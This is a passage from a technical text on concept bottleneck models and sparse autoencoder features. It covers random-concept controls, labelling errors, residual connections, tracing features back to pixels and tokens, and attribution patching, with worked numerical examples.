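Concept directions can come from a separate dataset with concept labels, such as Broden, whose images are labelled for objects, textures and settings. For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues take 50 images with the concept and 50 without, fit a linear classifier to the model's activations on them, and use the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept direction.

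Another source is a vision-language model, which relates images to text. If the backbone is the image half of such a model, like CLIP, the model's text vector for "yellow belly" can serve directly as the concept direction. For other backbones, the vision-language model labels the task's images, and a concept layer learns to predict those labels. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses a language model to list visual features of each class, then runs Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase. It counts a concept as present if the detector finds it with enough confidence.

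The third source is the backbone itself. Researchers train an SAE on its activations and name the features afterwards.

### Random concepts that classify well

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the head. They did this on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Elements, a synthetic set of coloured, textured shapes. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models with real concepts did only marginally better than models of the same size with random directions.

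As in the leakage experiments with random concepts, the scores preserve enough of the activations for the head to use. Srivastava and colleagues proved how well a linear head on $k$ random concepts can approximate a linear classifier with weights $w$ on the activations. The expected squared error is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

and zero from $k = d$ onwards, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction.

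Schmalwasser and colleagues show that far fewer concepts can be enough. Suppose the activations all lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, so that $a = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $z$ has $m$ entries. A random matrix $P$ with $K \ge m$ rows produces the scores $c = \sigma(Pa)$, where $\sigma$ is any invertible function. Undoing $\sigma$ gives $\sigma^{-1}(c) = PUz$. The matrix $PU$ has independent columns with probability 1, so its pseudoinverse, written $(PU)^\dagger$, recovers $z$ exactly. Multiplying by $U$ gives back the activations, and the original head's weights $W_g$ do the rest:

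$$h(c) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_g\, U (PU)^\dagger \sigma^{-1}(c)\big).$$

This head reproduces the original's output on every image. Meaningless concepts can therefore reach perfect fidelity as well as high accuracy.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of random directions needed in this case grows linearly with the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with $d$. Recovering the activations may then require a nonlinear head.

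The two-neuron bird network makes the consequence for attribution easy to see. Its later layers compute $2h_1 + 1.5h_2$, which gives the goldfinch photograph, with $h$ = (0.9, 0.8), a score of 3.0. Here are two pairs of arbitrary directions, labelled "yellow belly" and "black crown" for no reason at all, with the head that reproduces the original exactly:

| Directions | Concept scores | Head weights | "Yellow belly" attribution | "Black crown" attribution |
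|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | 1.18 and 0.24 | 2.4 and 0.7 | 2.83 | 0.17 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 and 0.1 | 2.5 and 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

Because the head is linear, the standard tools all return these attributions with a baseline of zero, and the ranking gets the best possible result on a deletion test. The ranking is complete, even though it has nothing to do with bellies or crowns.

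### A control with random concepts

Every pipeline of this kind should therefore include a control run with random concepts. The control should have the same number of concepts and an equally sparse head, because both affect the result. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) used random words as concepts on CUB. With 512 concepts, random words were as accurate as attributes written by GPT-3, but with 64 they did far worse. A single random draw can score well by chance, so the analyst should repeat the control, perhaps twenty times, as with the randomly initialised networks in the dead-salmon test.

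If a model beats the control, its concept directions contain more information about the task than expected by chance. Its labels may still be wrong, because swapping the names "belly" and "crown" would not change any accuracy figure. Checking the labels requires examining the concept layer directly.

### Concepts learned from different pictures

Faithfulness, in the sense that Schmalwasser and colleagues use, requires the concept layer to predict the true concepts as well as it can on the task's own images. A layer trained on Broden minimises its error on Broden's images instead, and stripes on a zebra may look little like stripes on a wing. This is covariate shift: the concept means the same thing in both sets, but the images differ. They bound the damage with a result from the theory of domain adaptation:

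$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda_{\text{ideal}}.$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ and $J_{\text{aux}}$ are the average absolute errors in the concept scores on the task's images and on the auxiliary images. $\Omega$ accounts for limited samples. $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ is the lowest combined error a single layer can achieve on both sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as negligible because the concept's meaning doesn't change, which is slightly optimistic, since a linear layer might be unable to express the same concept correctly in both sets.

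The remaining term, $\hat{d}$, measures how different the two sets of activations are. A classifier trained to tell the sets apart gives the estimate $\hat{d} \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is its error rate. If the classifier can only guess, $\hat{d}$ is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time, $\hat{d}$ is 1.6 and adds 0.8 to the bound. For scores between 0 and 1, a bound that high excludes very little, so the measure is more useful for ranking candidate datasets than for guaranteeing accuracy. It ranks them well, with a correlation between $\hat{d}$ and the actual loss of concept accuracy above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on CUB, although the CUB test compared only CUB and Broden. Computing $\hat{d}$ also requires no concept labels for the task.

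In Elements the true concepts are known, so Schmalwasser and colleagues could compare the trained head with a fixed one that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. The fixed head can't adapt to bad concept scores.

| Source of the concept layer | Concept accuracy in training | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained head | Fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
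| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

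The trained head was almost perfect in every row. The fixed head fell to 21% with concepts learned from abstract patterns, so the trained head must have been using the concept scores in a way that the concepts' names don't describe.

In the second row, concept accuracy is only 70%, yet the fixed head reaches 99%. The learned directions were almost parallel to the true ones (a cosine similarity of 0.97), so the low concept accuracy probably came from the cut-off between "present" and "absent", which would matter less to a head that compares scores with one another.

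### Labels that are wrong in a consistent way

Training on the task's own images removes the covariate shift, but the labels then come from a model that makes mistakes. Let $\tilde{c}(x)$ be its label for image $x$ and $c^*(x)$ the true one. Schmalwasser and colleagues take a linear concept layer that fits the model's labels as well as possible and ask whether changing its weights would fit the true labels better. The gradient of the true error is proportional to

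$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes a(x)\big].$$

Each entry in this table is the labelling error for one concept times the activation of one neuron, averaged over images. If every entry is zero, the layer is already the best one for the true labels. This happens when the labels are perfect, or when their errors are unrelated to the activations and so cancel out in the average. If a labeller labels an image as containing a boat whenever it detects water, its errors don't cancel out, and the concept layer learns to find water.

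Two proposed measures are the average size of the labelling error and its absolute correlation with each neuron. Large values of both indicate a problem with the concept. On Elements and on 50 of the CUB concepts, the labelling errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated significantly with many neurons, while errors from randomly flipped labels did not.

Random flips don't strictly meet the condition, because a flip always changes the label by −1 when the concept is present and by +1 when it is absent. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the layer learns probabilities closer to 0.75 and 0.25 than to 1 and 0. These probabilities are still on the correct side of 0.5, which is consistent with the 98% concept accuracy in the table.

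The correlation measure is less convincing as a way to choose a labeller. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation on Elements (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer it on this criterion. But its fixed-head accuracy was by far the worst, at 4%, when guessing among the 36 classes would give about 3%. The detector often missed the concepts, presumably because it was trained on natural photographs and the Elements images show geometric shapes on a white background. Both measures also require true concept labels for at least a sample of the task's images.

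*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of systematic error on CUB. VLG-CBM looks for each concept only in photographs of the species to which the language model assigned it. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random phrases like "bird pizza", the model still came close to the original's accuracy using one or two concepts per prediction. If "bird pizza" can be marked present only in goldfinch photographs, learning to detect it is nearly the same as learning to detect goldfinches. Accuracy with random phrases dropped substantially when the detector checked every photograph for every concept.

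### Residual connections

Even correct concepts may not be enough for the task. On CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' 170 concepts gave 52.0% accuracy, against 70.1% for the original. Their remedy is a residual connection, which adds a second prediction made directly from the activations:

$$\text{score} = g(c) + r(a).$$

They train the head $g$ first, freeze it, and then train the linear function $r$ to correct its remaining errors. Accuracy rose to 68.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 58.8% to 61.0% on CUB.

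A chart can give the residual its own bar, like the unnamed activations of a hybrid CBM, but the split between the residual and the named concepts is partly arbitrary, because the concept scores are themselves linear functions of the activations. Suppose belly is the only named concept in the two-neuron network, with score $h_1$. Crowns usually accompany bellies in the training photographs, so the head trained alone might give the belly a weight of 3. The residual then has to learn $-h_1 + 1.5h_2$ to restore the original's $2h_1 + 1.5h_2$. On the goldfinch, the belly contributes 2.7 and the residual 0.3. If the head had given the belly a weight of 2, the contributions would be 1.8 and 1.2. The two models compute the same function, but the belly appears to explain 90% of the score in the first and 60% in the second.

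Training the concepts first credits them with everything they can predict, including what they only correlate with. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's net effect may differ from its weight once the residual is added, and that the weights may not be causal. The variant in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* learns the weights for scores and activations together in one head, so the concepts do not get credit first.

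Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual mostly changed predictions when the concept head was unsure, and that these changes corrected mistakes. In editing experiments, they trained models on images with a misleading second object, such as tables that always appeared with dogs, then set the weight from "dog" to "table" to zero and rescaled the other weights. Accuracy on the affected class rose by 9.3 percentage points without a residual and 5.8 with one, probably because the residual still carried some information about dogs.

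*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the accuracy results but not the benefit of editing. Removing the misleading concept changed accuracy from 86.37% to 86.39%, and letting people choose which concepts to remove lowered it from 82.2% to 73.3%. The size of a concept's weight is thus a poor guide to the effect of deleting that concept, even within the rebuilt model.

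*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added a residual to post-hoc CBMs that had responded poorly to corrected concepts. Average performance improved slightly, but correcting concepts by hand helped no more than before.

The model of Marcou and colleagues, which is not post-hoc, shifts the residual along with a corrected concept by treating the logits of both as jointly normal. When a user moves the concept logits from their predicted means $\mu_c$ to corrected values $z_c$, the residual's mean moves by

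$$\Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(z_c - \mu_c),$$

where $\Sigma_{cc}$ holds the covariances among the concepts and $\Sigma_{rc}$ those between residual and concepts. Take one concept and one residual variable, with weights 2 and 1, and suppose the residual moves by half as much as the concept. Ignoring the model's rounding of both to 0 or 1, raising the belly logit by 1 adds 2 to the score directly and another 0.5 through the residual. The belly's bar in a SHAP chart would include only the 2.

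### Bottlenecks built from SAE features

Concepts taken from the backbone's own activations ought to suit it better than a list written in advance. De Santis and colleagues build such a model, called M-CBM, in four stages:

1. They train an SAE on the frozen backbone's activations and discard features that are almost never active.
2. They show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a feature strongly and ten that don't, and ask for a name.
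3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images per concept.
4. They train a new concept layer on those marks, and a sparse linear head on the task's labels.

How close the method stays to the original model depends on the stage. After the first stage, De Santis and colleagues passed the SAE's reconstructions to the original head, which kept 98.4% of its accuracy on CUB and 96.6% on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. By the fourth stage, the original head is gone, and so are the SAE features, which were used only to supply a vocabulary and help select images. Each score is now a prediction of GPT-4.1's answer. De Santis and colleagues chose this design because they regard a feature's name as a hypothesis that is hard to validate.

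The finished model is more accurate than its competitors when explanations are equally short. De Santis and colleagues measure length as the number of contributing concepts (NCC), the average number needed to cover 95% of the total absolute contribution. For contributions of 1.8, 1.2 and −0.1, the total is 3.1 and the first two cover 97% of it, so the count is 2. At an NCC of 5:

| Model | CUB | ImageNet |
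|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked on every image | 69.1% | too costly to run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 62.2% |

The accuracy gap to the original model is small, but task accuracy doesn't measure agreement with the original. In one example, M-CBM misdiagnosed a skin lesion, and setting the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" to zero corrected the diagnosis. This is good evidence about M-CBM's head, but it provides no evidence about the original network.

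In a random-concept control on CUB, M-CBM's real concepts beat random phrases when explanations were short (an NCC of 3 to 5), but the difference nearly disappeared from an NCC of about 10 upwards. The labels are also imperfect. On a sample of CUB photographs, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human annotations 69.5% of the time when it viewed 25 images at once, as in the pipeline, and 74.0% when it viewed them one at a time. Its true accuracy may be higher because the human annotations are noisy, but the test doesn't show whether its errors are systematic.

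Other designs keep more of the backbone's representation. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) rebuilds each image's activation vector as a sparse combination of concepts, though it too trains a new linear layer on the result. The Discover-then-Name CBM uses the SAE features of CLIP directly as its bottleneck and names each one after the text whose CLIP vector is nearest to the feature's direction. An attribution over that model refers to features of the backbone, but the names are less reliable. Byrman et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that many active features did not match their assigned concepts. Their improved naming method produced concepts that people found more interpretable, but accuracy fell slightly.

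To explain the original network, it seems better to stop after the SAE and keep the original head. The features' contributions to a class score are then exact for that head. The analyst can report the error term separately and doesn't have to wonder what a newly trained head has learned. The feature names still need checking, but a wrong name can be corrected without changing the numbers.

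## Tracing a feature back to pixels and tokens

A common way to check a feature's name is to run a second attribution, with the feature as the output and the pixels or tokens as the inputs.

### Two attributions in a row

Let $\phi_i$ be feature $i$'s contribution to the output, and let $A_i(p)$ be the attribution of input part $p$ to that feature. The part's contribution through that feature is then

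$$R_i(p) = \phi_i \, \frac{A_i(p)}{\sum_q A_i(q)}.$$

In the goldfinch example, suppose the bird's head contributes 0.6 of the 0.9 yellow-belly score, its belly contributes 0.2 and the background contributes 0.1, while the other two scores come entirely from the head.

| Feature | Through the head | Through the belly | Through the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
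| Black crown | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Long beak | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| All features | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.9 |

An ordinary heat map of the goldfinch score would show only the bottom row, which looks reasonable. The top row shows that two-thirds of the "yellow belly" contribution came from the head. Dividing by the total can produce very large shares when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel. If two patches contribute 5 and −4.9 to a feature, the total is 0.1 and their shares are 50 and −49.

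For an SAE feature, the second attribution runs only through the original model's earlier layers and the SAE's encoder. The encoder receives the true activation, so the error term doesn't affect this attribution.

Many researchers use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) here. It starts from a unit's value and divides it among the units below in proportion to what each added to the sum:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}} R_k,$$

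where $a_j$ is a lower unit's activation and $w_{jk}$ its weight to unit $k$. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) adds a mask to the backward pass, so that relevance can reach the input only through chosen hidden units. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses this on a network that reads DNA, to find which bases feed one unit on its way to the output for a given cell type.

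*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds an image classifier whose class score is an exact sum of concept contributions, with each concept's activation an exact sum of pixel contributions. The sums are exact because the layers and the SAE encoder have no bias terms, and the layers compute $\tilde{W}(x)\,x$, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so these sums describe the rebuilt classifier.

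Even when contributions add up exactly to the output, they don't predict the effect of deleting an input. For example, one such unit multiplies the weighted sum of its inputs by the cosine between weights and input. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (0.6, 0.8), its output is 1, and the two contributions are 0.36 and 0.64. Deleting the second input lowers the output by 0.784 rather than 0.64, because the cosine falls too.

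### Thresholds, saturation and context

A ReLU feature that is switched off has a derivative of zero with respect to every pixel, so a gradient map can't show what would have switched it on. Many SAEs use a TopK rule instead, which keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the scores for belly, crown and beak are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.69. If covering a patch lowers only the crown score, by 0.02, the derivative predicts a crown activation of 0.68. But the beak now ranks second, so the crown activation drops to 0 and the beak activation rises from 0 to 0.69.

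Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers of small language models and found that setting one active feature to zero changed which features the next SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. For one pair on Pythia-70M, the usual derivative-based prediction had a median error of 0.739 relative to the size of the true change. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted scores cut this to 0.121. In a ReLU pair, features that crossed zero made up only 5% of the squared change, because a ReLU activation grows from zero instead of jumping. The correction improved predictions of the feature changes, but on subject–verb agreement it made predictions of the change in the model's output less accurate.

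Concept scores that pass through a sigmoid can saturate, so it is safer to trace the logit. At a score of 0.9973 the sigmoid's slope is 0.0027, which shrinks every pixel's gradient by the same factor. The map keeps its shape, but the concept contributes almost nothing to any sum over concepts. Occlusion has a similar problem, since covering the belly might lower the logit by 2 but the score only from 0.997 to 0.980.

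Attention also makes features harder to trace, because it moves information between positions. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) notes that activations in later layers probably contain information from earlier tokens, so a feature that is active on "bank" may be responding to "river" three words earlier. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) adds that a feature can work by changing where the model attends, which a comparison with individual tokens can't reveal. Many features are simpler. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens.

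### Concept scores that rest on the wrong region

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) applied integrated gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) to bottleneck models trained on CUB. The saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. Independent training gave the same result as joint training, so leakage caused by the task loss can't be the whole explanation. But the evidence consisted of example images, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that the saliency methods might be unsuitable.

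*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) ran LRP through both stages and measured the distance from the most relevant pixel to the annotated body part. This distance averaged about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. It was about a third greater with integrated gradients than with LRP or plain gradients. The network was the same, so some of the error must have come from the attribution method.

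*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested models without heat maps, by changing parts of the image and recording how far each concept score moved. On CUB, blacking out the relevant part moved the score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. The gap was wider on COCO, a set of everyday scenes with objects as the concepts (0.144 against 0.095).

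A harsher test searched for the pixel changes outside the concept's region that would most change the concept's score. On simple pictures of squares and triangles, a seven-layer model got the worst possible result, 1.0, even though the shapes varied independently and offered no shortcut. Raman and colleagues take this as a failure of locality. But masking the correct shape changed that model's scores by 0.50, while masking another shape changed them by only 0.05. The model seems to have relied mainly on the correct shape, and the search found a weakness that would rarely show up with ordinary pictures.

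Later work attributes much of this problem to the training labels. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024), each image showed three playing cards and each concept was one card. When the combinations varied, most concepts had 70–80% of their positive LRP relevance on the correct card. When every hand of a given type contained the same cards, most concepts did not, although concept accuracy was still 99.99%. For example, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so nothing in training distinguished them.

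CUB's species-level labels create the same problem, which is why the 33-pixel model in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* scored so many concepts about other body parts from the head. This was visible without an attribution tool because each score comes from a single known patch. Blurring the head lowered head-concept scores by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered their concepts' scores by only 0.135. Even with labels for each photograph, scores peaked near the correct part for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

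*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports that models without human concept labels have a similar problem and often attend to visually unrelated regions. The most direct remedy is to supply the regions during training. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this on six datasets and counted a hit when a 90 × 90 pixel window around the heat map's peak touched the annotated region. On CUB, the hit rate was 98.4% with the region losses and 17.8% without them. Concept accuracy hardly changed, with a mean average precision of 32.0 against 32.8, so it did not reveal that the scores were based on the wrong regions.

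In the same comparison, *SL-CBM* (2026), a design meant to improve locality, had a hit rate of 24.3% on CUB, compared with 56.2% for an ordinary sequential CBM. *SL-CBM* defines locality by whether a concept is still recognisable after its own heat map has masked the image, which is a different test from checking where the peak falls.

A peak in the correct region doesn't prove that the concept score depends on that region. Yan and colleagues use one loss that trains the score to fall when its region is removed and to stay the same when another region is removed. Leaving out this loss barely changed the hit rate on CUB (98.2%). But across the six datasets, removing the correct region then lowered the score by only 0.10–0.84 standard deviations, compared with 0.20–3.26 for the full method.

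### Features that are active away from their cause

People usually name an SAE feature in a vision model by looking at the patches where it is most active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) shows how this can mislead. One feature in the image model CLIP was most active on a patch of background floor, but attribution traced that activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face, so the researchers named it "despair".

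Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), treats the feature's activation $z_k$ on image $I$ as the output to explain. The feature's effective receptive field is the set of all patches with their attributions:

$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\ A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}.$$

To compute $A$, they propagate relevance from the SAE feature back through the encoder and then through the transformer to the image. By default they use AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for attention. They compared it with integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled combinations of patches.

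The comparison used an insertion test, which starts from a blank image, adds patches in order of importance, and measures how quickly the feature's activation recovers. Activation recovered much faster when patches were ranked by attribution than when they were ranked by where the feature was active, and AttnLRP did best of the four methods. The results are shown as curves without exact scores, so the size of AttnLRP's lead is hard to judge.

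Han, Kim and Kwak also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand for ones whose most active patches didn't match the receptive field. Before layer 9, such features were rare and all of them were active only at the class token, an extra position that summarises the image. Their share peaked at about 14% at layer 22. With 100 features, the margin of error is around 7 percentage points, and they acknowledge that the judgments were subjective. The count also depends on the attribution map being right.

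The insertion test is better evidence than the maps alone because it is an intervention. However, a few patches on a blank canvas look unlike any photograph. The test shows that the chosen patches are enough to activate the feature on the blank canvas, but other patches might activate it equally well in the full picture.

### Stable attributions in a clinical language model

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, carried the two-stage approach over to text. They fine-tuned the language model ModernBERT to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls using text generated from clinical records; it was right 72% of the time. They then trained an SAE on the final layer and applied six methods, with and without it: feature ablation, raw activations, layer conductance, gradient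 SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation. To get from features to tokens they use

$$\Phi_k = \sum_i \psi_i \, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_k},$$

where $\psi_i$ is the importance of SAE feature $a_i$ and $x_k$ is an entry of the input embedding.

The formula is the chain rule only if $\psi_i$ is a derivative. If $\psi_i$ is a contribution, strongly active features count twice. Suppose $a_1 = 4x_1$, $a_2 = x_2$, the output is $a_1 + 4a_2$, and both inputs are 1. Each input contributes 4 to the output, and so does each feature. But putting the features' contributions into the formula assigns 16 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$.

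The study's main measure was stability. Relative input stability (RIS) is the largest relative change in the attribution $\phi$ per relative change in the input, over small changes that leave the predicted class alone:

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \,/\, \|\phi(x)\|}{\|x - x'\| \,/\, \|x\|}.$$

Relative output stability (ROS) divides by the change in the model's output instead. Lower is better for both. The SAE made almost no difference for the gradient-based methods, whose RIS stayed near 5.6 and ROS near 16.93. A separate network, trained to produce a consensus of the six attributions, improved much more. With the SAE, its RIS fell from about 5.1 to 1.6 for Alzheimer's patients and 1.0 for controls. Its training loss included RIS and ROS, so its good scores partly reflect that training.

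Stability can't establish faithfulness. A method that always gave the word "patient" a score of 1 and every other word 0 would have a perfect RIS of 0 for any model. Mamalakis and colleagues also gave the highest-scoring tokens to ChatGPT, which found more coherent clinical indicators in the versions that used the SAE. This is evidence of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Deleting the highest-scoring tokens and measuring the change in diagnosis would test more directly whether the model relied on them.

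### Blaming the feature, the tool or the model

When the map for "leg color" misses the leg, the tool may have traced the score badly, the model may be predicting leg color from the body, or the feature may have the wrong name. To help tell these apart, the analyst can cover the highlighted region and the leg one at a time, and compare each change in the score with the change from covering an unrelated region of the same size.

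| Covering the highlighted region | Covering the named region | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature falls | No change | The map is right, and the feature doesn't match its name |
| No change | Feature falls | The tool traced the feature badly |
| Feature falls | Feature falls | The feature uses both, and the map is incomplete |
| No change | No change | Saturation, or evidence in several places; check the logit and cover both together |

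For the CUB models, later evidence mostly supports the explanation in the top row. Margeloiu and colleagues were right that the concept scores often depend on the wrong parts of the bird, even if their maps weren't reliable enough to show which parts.

When a feature's name doesn't match the input it responds to, the fix depends on whether the name was chosen before or after training. In a concept bottleneck, people choose the names before training, so a "leg color" score that depends on the body is a fault in the model, and fixing it requires better labels or region supervision. Analysts name SAE features after training, so if a feature called "floor" turns out to depend on pills and a frowning face, they can rename it.

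## Attribution to sparse autoencoder features inside the original model

Tracing an SAE feature back to pixels or tokens involves only the layers before it. The feature's effect on the output depends on the layers after it, which can stay unchanged from the original model.

### Keeping the error term

As before, the analyst writes the activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus the error term:

$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon,$$

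where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The sum equals $h$ however good or bad the SAE is, so the later layers $G$ still produce the original output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} = \nabla G(h) \cdot d_i.$$

This is the original model's derivative at its own activation in the direction $d_i$. A bad SAE gives uninteresting directions, but the derivatives along them are still correct. By contrast, Xie and Al-Moubayed ran SHAP on a probe over SAE features, so the values described the probe rather than the original model.

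Ablation also takes place inside the original model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* points out that setting $z_i$ to zero and leaving everything else unchanged is the same as subtracting $z_i d_i$ from $h$ once.

The error term $\varepsilon$ must stay fixed during these calculations. It equals $h - \hat{h}$, so if it could vary with the features, an equal and opposite change in the error would cancel any change in the reconstruction, and every feature would have a derivative of zero. Marks and colleagues therefore block derivatives through $\varepsilon$. This also distorts the derivatives for earlier layers, so they copy the derivative from just after the SAE to just before it, which makes the derivatives for those layers exact again.

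If the analyst drops the error term, $G$ runs on $\hat{h}$ instead of $h$. Suppose the later layers of the bird network compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, the signal that needs both a yellow belly and a black crown. The goldfinch photograph has $h$ = (0.9, 0.8), which gives an output of 0.7. Its reconstruction is (0.8, 0.7), which gives 0.5. If the threshold were 1.6 instead of 1, the output would be 0.1 with the error term and 0 without it. Dropping the error term would then make the derivative zero for every feature, so an attribution tool would show no effect from belly or crown, even though the signal is on in the original model.

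### Attribution patching

The exact effect of changing feature $i$ from $z_i$ to $z'_i$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}_i = F(z_1, \dots, z'_i, \dots, z_k) - F(z).$$

Measuring it takes a separate forward pass for each feature. Attribution patching replaces the exact effect with the first term of its Taylor expansion:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i \approx (z'_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}(z).$$

One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the features. The new value $z'_i$ often comes from a contrasting input. For subject–verb agreement, Marks and colleagues pair "The teacher" with "The teachers" and take the output to be $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. Computing the attributions for such a pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are. When there is no natural contrast, they set $z'_i$ to zero.

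The integrated-gradients version averages the derivative over $N$ points between the two values:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i \approx (z'_i - z_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\big(\alpha z + (1 - \alpha) z'\big), \qquad \alpha = 0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}.$$

The yellow-belly feature has an activation of 0.8 on the goldfinch photograph. Setting it to zero moves $h$ from (0.9, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.8). The threshold signal falls from 0.7 to 0, so the true drop is 0.7. The slope at the photograph is 1, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.8. This is too high because the slope is 0 on the last part of the path, where the signal is already off. With ten points, the slope is 1 at eight of them, so integrated gradients predicts 0.64.

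| Calculation for the yellow-belly feature | Drop in output |
|---|---|
| Ablation, error term kept | 0.70 |
| Attribution patching | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, belly alone, 10 points | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients, belly and crown together, many points | 0.37 |
| Ablation, error term dropped | 0.50 |

The fourth row matters in practice because moving all of a layer's features together takes much less compute than moving them one at a time. But moving them together divides the 0.7 between belly and crown, as in the earlier AND example, so the result no longer estimates the effect of removing the belly alone.

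### How good the estimate is

Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was generally accurate for both features and error terms, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output). Integrated gradients with ten points was clearly better there, so they used it for their main experiments.

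Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied where the error comes from. If $\delta$ is the change in an activation and $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the output, the estimate misses $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ plus a smaller remainder. They propose a reliability score,

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\text{estimate}|},$$

which the analyst can compute without running the intervention. For example, if the output is $a^2$ and $a$ goes from 1 to 0, the estimate is −2, the true effect is −1, and the score is 0.5. Adding the missing term, which is 1, corrects the estimate exactly.

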